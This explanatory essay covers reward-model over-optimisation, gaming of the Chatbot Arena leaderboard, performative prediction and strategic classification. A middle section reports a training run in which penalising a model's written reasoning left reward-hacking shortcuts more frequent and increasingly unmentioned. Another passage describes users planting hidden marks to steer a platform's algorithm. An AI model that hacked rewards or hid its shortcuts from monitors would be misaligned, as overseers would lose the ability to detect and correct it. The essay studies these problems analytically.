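Here *R* is the gain in true quality over an average answer, and *d* is how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The constant *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Formally, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* grows very slowly as *n* rises.

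With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the curve gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 24 million answers would be no better than taking the first one. The small reward model's score keeps rising up to that point, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were steadily improving.

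For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the researchers found a slightly different curve:

*R(d) = d(α − β log d)*

Quality again rises to a peak and then declines. It returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes until one fitted, which is normally a reason for caution. However, they chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the new results well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

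### Why the gain turns into a loss

Random error in the reward model explains part of the disappointment. If a score is the sum of true quality and random noise, and both vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average, because the other point is luck. Gao and colleagues show that this kind of error shrinks the gain from choosing higher-scoring answers but cannot reverse it.

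The decline must have another cause, and the researchers think the main one is that optimizing heavily for the reward model's score produces answers unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get. Choosing the longest of six sensible answers may then do no harm, but training for length could eventually produce pages of padding.

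Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. The standard penalty for moving too far from the starting model worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

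Some newer training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to people's comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge quality, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

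How far can developers safely push a model when they have a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

*√min(log M, K)*

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. If *K* is much smaller than log *M*, the developers are wasting data. If it is much larger, they risk over-optimisation.

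Because of the logarithm, extra data helps less and less. The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. If the gain followed the formula exactly, that 500-fold increase would raise it by only about 40%. Doubling the data raises the sensible limit on *K* by about 0.7, whether a developer starts with a thousand comparisons or a million.

The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain when the labels contained no noise, and about 95% to 96% when random noise changed a third of them. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the square root in the formula is less certain than the slow growth of the gain. A large reward model again stood in for people, and Aouad and colleagues mostly simulated the effect of training by selecting or reweighting existing answers. Their noise was also random, whereas hurried raters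 who always choose the longer answer make systematic errors.

Both sets of experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the judge it imitates, so they cannot show whether the judge was right. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation, since people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The GPT-4o update probably suffered from this kind of error in users' judgments. A reward model trained on more thumbs data would have predicted users' clicks more accurately, but if users click on flattery, training on those predictions would have produced more of it.

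### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ranks

AI companies also compete for public approval on leaderboards. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, which began in 2023. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

The site uses the Bradley–Terry method to fit a score to each model from the votes, just as developers fit a reward model to raters' choices. This is fairer than counting wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties, and a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52%.

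The ranking method can compare two models that were never matched against each other. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A would beat C. This works only if the models' recorded results are a fair sample of how they perform.

### Private tests and selective release

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the sample was unfair. They examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the board. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of their models to voters unusually rarely.

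"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 active between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories, and suspect that only some providers knew about the option.

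This is best-of-*n* again, with companies choosing among models instead of answers. To see how much luck matters, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. With errors that large, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above the model's true level.

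Companies usually test versions that differ from each other. In a second trial, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. Part of that gap may exist because voters really do prefer one version. If so, choosing that version is ordinary product development, although the company is still optimising for voters' taste.

The size of the total advantage is less clear. In one place, Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another, at about 50 points from 20 versions. The gain is certainly positive, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average.

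Companies also received unequal shares of the data. Google received an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The site had also stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Arena data can help a company climb the leaderboard. The researchers trained a model on different mixtures of examples and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions that closely predicts results on the main leaderboard. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks.

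Singh and colleagues also point out that a company could submit one version of a model to a leaderboard and release another to the public. Meta did this with Llama 4 Maverick, and the high score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena revised its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer.

LMArena replied to Singh and colleagues that a provider is not treated unfairly when another chooses to submit more models. This does not address their objection that providers can publish only their best scores. If every company tested 27 versions and published only the best result, the scores would still be too high. If only some companies did so, one that could afford just a single test would also rank too low. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time.

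Companies still test models under other names before release. In September 2026 a model labelled "3.8 Flash" appeared on LMArena and performed close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google later confirmed that it was Gemini 4 Argon, according to 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026). Hiding a model's name is legitimate because voters who recognised the model might vote for its maker. The practice becomes a problem when a company tests many versions and the public sees only the one that scored best.

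### AI developers and law schools

AI companies respond to the Arena ranking much as law schools did to the U.S. News ranking, with managers learning how it works and looking for ways to rise. But an AI company can retrain its model on Arena data, while a law school has to persuade professors and students to change, and they may resist. The model has no career or principles of its own to defend against the ranking.

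AI companies can shift training data, engineers' time and private tests towards what Arena voters like, much as law schools moved money into brochures and scholarships for high scorers. Singh and colleagues' training experiment shows what a company could gain this way, but not how much any company has shifted. Selective release requires no change to the models, so it is more like law schools improving their median test score by moving weaker students to the evening programme.

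The two rankings also differ in whether a high rank can directly help produce the results that justify it. A high rank could bring a law school more applicants and perhaps better reputation ratings. Arena voters do not know which model they are judging until they have voted, so a high rank cannot directly win a model more votes. A successful company may still receive more data from the site and use it to improve its models' scores. The leaderboard could then reflect its own visitors' preferences more accurately while becoming a worse guide for a hospital or law firm choosing a model.

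### A penalty on written reasoning

People who vote on an answer usually judge only the finished text. Many models write out their reasoning first, and developers read it to learn how a model reached its answer. The reasoning can reveal reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

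During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. At the start, 11.2% of the shortcuts were missing from the reasoning, and by the end 36.4% were.

Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned. If the 26% rise applies to shortcuts as a whole, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

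In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the reasoning did not affect the reward, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves, which might have become more common without the penalty.

Similar accidents do not always cause such damage. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accidentally let graders see models' written reasoning during training. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with its analysis. The effect may depend on what the grader rewards and how strongly.

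The Google result resembles how people behave when they are measured. Truck drivers who could no longer hide extra hours drove faster, and call-centre agents learned to draw out words that the software counted as signs of satisfaction. In each case, the measure improved more than what it was meant to represent.

But people respond to what they think a measure means. The job applicants who expected an AI assessor changed how they described themselves before anyone had scored them. Training, in contrast, depends on the rewards a model's outputs actually receive. If reasoning that mentions a shortcut receives a lower reward than reasoning that omits it, training makes the omission more likely, whether or not the model represents the penalty or aims to conceal anything.

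The difference may narrow as models improve. Gao and colleagues thought a capable enough model might one day actively manipulate its reward, and warned that their curves might then no longer hold. A model that can work out what a grader looks for could adapt to that grader before receiving any reward from it, as an applicant does.

Hiding a reward formula from a model offers little protection, because training may use millions of rewards and each one carries some information about what the formula favours. By contrast, when a marketplace hides its formula, freelancers have only a few unexplained changes in their scores to learn from. Instead of relying on secrecy, developers can keep the model's written reasoning out of the reward. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

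## Mathematical models of scores that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. A score at work can do this, because a manager who sees it may give the worker better shifts or closer supervision, and either can change how the worker does next. Textbook machine learning assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes, much as a weather forecast doesn't affect the rain.

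The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would act on a published forecast and so change the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review, describes how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote and the forecast sways some voters. The result cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast must therefore come true even after everyone has read it.

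Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They write *D(t)* for the data that appear once an organisation uses model *t*. Model *t* is stable if no other model has a lower error on *D(t)*, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that would appear after people responded to it.

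### A score that pushes two groups apart

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a workplace score. Suppose a call centre has two groups of new agents, those with experience (*X* = +1) and those without (*X* = −1). Before the call centre introduces a score, 60% of the experienced agents and 40% of the others meet their monthly target.

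The company introduces a score that predicts each agent's chance of success as *1/2 + tX*, where *t* is the strength of the score. At *t* = 0 everyone gets the same prediction, and at *t* = 0.1 the predictions are 60% and 40%. High scorers get better shifts, which help them meet the target, so the actual chance of success is

*1/2 + (m + et)X*

Here *m* = 0.1 is the difference that existed anyway, and *e* = 0.3 measures how strongly the score affects results through the shifts.

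A model trained on the old records has *t* = 0.1. Once the company uses it, success rates move to 63% and 37%, so retraining gives *t* = 0.13. Retraining again gives 0.139, and the strength eventually settles at *m/(1 − e)*, or 0.143. At this stable score, the predicted success rates of about 64% and 36% match the actual rates.

To find the optimal score, count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and square the gap between each outcome and its prediction. The average squared error is

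*0.25 − 2mt + (1 − 2e)t²*

This is smallest at *t = m/(1 − 2e)*, or 0.25.

| Score | Strength *t* | Predicted success | Actual success | Gap in points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 0 | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 20 | 0.250 |
| Trained on old records | 0.1 | 60% and 40% | 63% and 37% | 26 | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 29 | 0.230 |
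| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 67.5% and 32.5% | 35 | 0.225 |

The error falls because the score has widened the gap between the groups, which makes each agent's result easier to predict. If the groups are the same size, half of all agents meet the target in every row, so the number who meet it does not rise as the score becomes more accurate.

The optimal score also exaggerates, giving experienced agents a 75% chance of success when 67.5% of them succeed. It still has the lowest error because the exaggeration widens the real gap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the existing data. A company that only retrained its model would not find the optimal score, because its error on data from the stable score is 0.241, higher than the stable score's own error. But a company that tried scores of different strengths in different offices and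 kept the most accurate one could end up with the optimal score without anyone intending to widen the gap.

Goodhart's law describes a measure that becomes less informative under pressure, but the measure here becomes more accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating performative prediction as merely a new name for Goodhart's law.

Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if

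*ε < γ/β*

where *ε* measures how far the data move when the model changes, *β* how sharply the slope of the error function responds to the data, and *γ* how strongly the error function curves. When the condition fails, the model may swing back and forth forever. Suppose managers coach a team only if its predicted chance of success is below 50%, and that coached teams always succeed while the others always fail. A prediction of failure brings coaching and success, so the retrained model predicts success. The coaching then stops and the team fails.

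### When lower accuracy is good news

Suppose the call centre gives the better shifts to low scorers, so that *e* is −0.3. Retraining settles at a strength of 0.077, and the gap between the groups narrows from 20 points to about 15. The squared error is 0.244, compared with 0.240 for a score that affects no one, and a manager who looked only at accuracy would prefer the policy that widened the gap.

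A government employment office may face the same choice. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which job seekers will be out of work for a long time. Caseworkers are more likely to send high-risk people to training courses. If the courses work, those people find jobs sooner and the predictions turn out wrong.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to radiation. They die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, and the model becomes better at predicting who will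 survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show that the same rise in accuracy can accompany harm or benefit. Their mathematics allows only two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. If radiotherapy helps everyone to some degree, giving it only to patients with a good outlook does harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, but does good if it used to treat no one. Accuracy rises in both cases, so an evaluator also has to know who would have received treatment without the model.

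They also found that if a model's predictions match outcomes both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has changed nothing and so has been useless for decisions. The call-centre scores are consistent with this finding, since the score trained on old records matched only the old success rates and the stable score matches only the new ones.

### Applicants who game a cut-off

In another group of models, people see the rule and deliberately change what it measures, unlike the call-centre agents in the example, who never try to influence their scores. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used book ownership to select pupils, parents could improve their children's chances by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

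Strategic classification is a game with two players. The first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The second sees the rule and can alter their own data at a cost. They do so only if acceptance is worth more to them than the lowest cost of securing it. The first player tries to choose a rule that will still be accurate after this response. Perdomo and colleagues point out that this is a special case of performative prediction, one that assumes a particular theory of how people react.

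Suppose an employer wants applicants whose true skill is above 70 out of 100. The job is worth £1,000 to each applicant, and faking one point on the test costs £100, so applicants will fake up to ten points. A cut-off of 70 therefore admits everyone whose true skill is above 60. Raising the cut-off to 80 admits only those above 70, as the employer intended.

Applicants bear the cost of the higher cut-off. Someone with a true skill of 72 now has to spend £800 faking eight points to get a job they were already good enough for. Researchers call this cost social burden, and the employer's accuracy figure doesn't include it. The higher cut-off is also unfair if faking costs some people more than others. An applicant with a true skill of 72 who has to pay £200 a point can afford only five points and will fail.

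Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method classified reviews better than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. The reviews were real, but the researchers modelled how spammers would respond. They also doubt that keeping a rule secret prevents gaming for long, since people can often work out the rule from its decisions. TalentFinder's freelancers, however, struggled to do so.

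### Scores that draw out real improvement

A student who wants a better mark can study as well as cheat, but the strategic classification game models every response as cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a score can be designed so that useful effort is the best way to raise it.

In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. In the simplest version, an hour of study adds two points to each. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds three points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds three to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. But if each mark counts for half, an hour of study raises the grade by two points and an hour of cheating or copying by only 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the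 test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

No weighting works if cheating and copying are too easy. If each activity added five points an hour, a student could match an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, and have 12 minutes left to raise the grade further. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle to drawing out the desired effort. They also proved that if any rule that rewards higher marks can draw out that effort, a weighted sum can too.

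A call centre could use the same principle by counting repeat calls as well as measuring sentiment. Coaxing customers into saying "great" raises the sentiment score, but fixing the fault they called about raises it and also stops them from calling again. Using both measures might therefore make honest work the best strategy, even if coaxing remained the quickest way to raise the sentiment score.

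To choose the weights, the employer needs to know how much each kind of effort raises each measure, which the theory takes as given. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya in which researchers gave 1,557 people a phone app that imitated digital lenders and paid them cash according to how they used their phones. The researchers estimated how hard it was for people to change their behaviour, then built those estimates into the scoring rule.

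Newer papers study who games a score and for how long. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people can improve, which takes more effort but always works, or try gaming, which may fail. People close to the cut-off choose gaming. If that is right, an employer should look for gaming mainly among workers who are about to miss a bonus. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) replaces the single cut-off with a series of tests designed to reward improvement. In its simulations, people who never gamed did best in the long run. Neither result shows how actual workers would respond.

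### When people's signals respond to the system

These models suggest three inferences about AI systems trained on signals that people produce. Each inference depends on conditions that a developer can check. The most basic is that the signals change in response to the system.

There is good evidence that the order of search results changes what people click. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) tested this on Google and Bing without the companies' help. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and they made about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When ads or shopping boxes also appeared, moving the top result down reduced its clicks by 66%.

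Clicks on search results depend on the order of the results as well as on what people want. A search engine that treated clicks as a measure of preference alone could therefore keep a page at the top partly because it was already there. Engineers have developed ways to correct for position.

People also try to influence what a system learns about them. In a lab experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants changed their behaviour when they believed this would bring better recommendations. In a survey afterwards, some said they try to help the algorithm on the platforms they normally use, and others said they try to hide information from it.

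Such a response need not ruin the data. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr (2024) asked 1,408 people to solve packing puzzles with help from a model's recommendations. The aim was to fit the most valuable items into a knapsack. People often improved on the recommendations. Sühr estimates that if developers kept training new models on these assisted answers, performance would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. This estimate extrapolates from the participants' answers, not from many rounds of retraining.

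The inference holds only if the system reaches the people whose signals it later learns from. A model trained only on letters written before it existed has not influenced those letters. Developers also need to distinguish a change in people's judgment from a change in what they are judging. Paid raters' choices differ from last year's partly because they are comparing answers from a new chatbot. To test whether the chatbot has changed raters' taste, a developer could ask frequent users and people who have never used it to judge the same pairs of answers.

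### When accuracy rises because people conform

A model can become more accurate because people come to behave as it predicts. Algorithms that learn from human comparisons assume a formula for how people choose between options, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether people's choices can be deliberately changed to fit that formula. The researchers tried showing people extra information, training them, and rewording the question. All three could make choices fit the formula better, though rewording had a significant effect only in some settings.

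Teaching raters to use the same standard was meant to help the software infer what people wanted, and it may do that. If one rater judges a robot's route by its result so far and another by where it seems to be heading, their choices are easier to interpret once both have learned the same standard. The experiments are only indirect evidence about chatbots, because they involved tasks with several steps. Chatbot raters usually compare single answers, for which the competing formulas differ little.

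When outcomes conform to a prediction, that is a problem if the prediction was a poor guide to what people need. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an extreme example in which outcomes follow predictions almost exactly. If the predicted chance of success is 50% or less, the true chance is one percentage point higher than predicted, and if it is above 50%, the true chance is one point lower. Predicting that everyone will fail therefore leads to 1% succeeding, and predicting that everyone will succeed leads to 99%. Both predictions have a squared error of 0.01, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose the one under which almost everyone succeeds.

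A developer can attribute a rise in accuracy to conformity only if outcomes moved towards the predictions, as they did when high scorers got the better shifts, and the developer measured accuracy on signals from people the system had already influenced. If accuracy rises equally among people who have had no contact with the system, a better model is the more likely explanation.

### When fresh data repeat the error

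Developers usually respond to changing data by collecting more and retraining. This works when something other than the model caused the change, but it may fail when the model did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce give no reason to doubt them. In the call-centre example, another million monthly results would confirm that about 64% of experienced agents succeed, but would not show that the figure was 60% without the score.

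A model's predictions can match outcomes even when the model is useless. In Perdomo's example, a forecaster who randomly alternates between 50% and a figure very slightly above it will be right on average, and the forecasts will pass almost any test against the data. Yet they explain none of the variation in who succeeds, and their squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in that example. Perdomo also proved that when predictions shape results, it is always possible to make forecasts that match outcomes, so a good match by itself is weak evidence that a model is useful.

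The inference requires that nearly all the new data come from people under the model's influence, and it also depends on how strong that influence is. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under fairly strict conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. Fresh comparisons can also correct a reward model after over-optimisation, provided the raters' judgment has not shifted with it.

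*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes that developers escape the echo chamber by assigning predictions at random and checking whether outcomes differ between people who received different ones. If they do, the predictions are affecting the outcomes. Random scores would be unfair if pay or dismissal depended on them, but the call centre could assign shifts by lottery for a few months instead. If shifts were the only way the score affected results, the gap between the groups would return to 20 points.

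Companies that cannot run an experiment should at least record the predictions they acted on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, in some settings, analysts can use these records to separate the effect of a prediction from the reasons for it. This is difficult when the model always gives the same person the same finely graded score, because analysts then have no similar person with a different score for comparison.

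*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that some methods for reaching a stable model may favour less varied data and increase bias. For example, a call-centre model could stabilise faster if it ignored data on agents with unusual careers, but its scores for those agents would be less accurate.

### What fieldwork finds that the models omit

In the call-centre example, success means the same thing in every row of the table. In the workplaces that sociologists studied, its meaning often changed. Four stars went from praise to a warning on freelance sites, and law school careers advisers began spending much of their time tracing graduates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework does not adequately capture what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people changes the categories themselves. If a call centre gradually comes to count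 a call as good when the customer says "perfect", a model can get better at predicting good calls every year while customers get less help.

The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But some freelancers feared an unexplained drop in their score more if they had already experienced one, so the same score could affect them differently the second time. Researchers have extended the mathematics to cases where history matters, but using it still requires finding out which parts of that history people remember.

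The standard game of strategic classification makes the stronger assumption that everyone knows the rule and responds in the way that benefits them most. The job applicants who expected an AI assessor, however, acted on a guess about what would score well. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the stable models that the theory predicts may cease to exist if even a small share of people do not respond strategically.

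The models also usually leave out the people who produce the record. Amazon's managers could excuse idle time, so a model fitted to the warehouse records would mix workers' responses to the rate with managers' responses to workers, and a researcher would have no way to separate the two.

Collective resistance is only partly missing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a model in which a group of users plants a signal in its data, such as a hidden mark in every video it uploads, and labels those videos so that a platform's algorithm learns to associate the mark with a result the group wants. If the group makes up a share *α* of the data and the mark otherwise appears with frequency *ξ*, the chance that the plan works is at least

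*1 − ξ(1 − α)/α*

With 1% of the data and a mark that otherwise appears once in 10,000 items, this is about 99%. The formula assumes that the platform learns the pattern accurately and does not notice and remove the mark.

That kind of action leaves the platform in charge of the rule. By contrast, the law schools that stopped sending data to U.S. News helped bring about a new formula, and unions bargain over whether an employer may use a score at all. In performative prediction, the organisation chooses a model and the population responds, but the population normally cannot change the definition of success or make the organisation withdraw the model.

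*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that the field is wrong to treat performativity as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium, and calls for continuous involvement by institutions instead. The objection is strong where people disagree about what a score should measure, because retraining a model cannot settle that disagreement. It is weaker where they agree on the goal and want to know whether a score is helping. For example, a works council negotiating over the call-centre score would benefit from knowing that 9 points of the 29-point gap came from the shifts, and would need the mathematics or a lottery to find that out.
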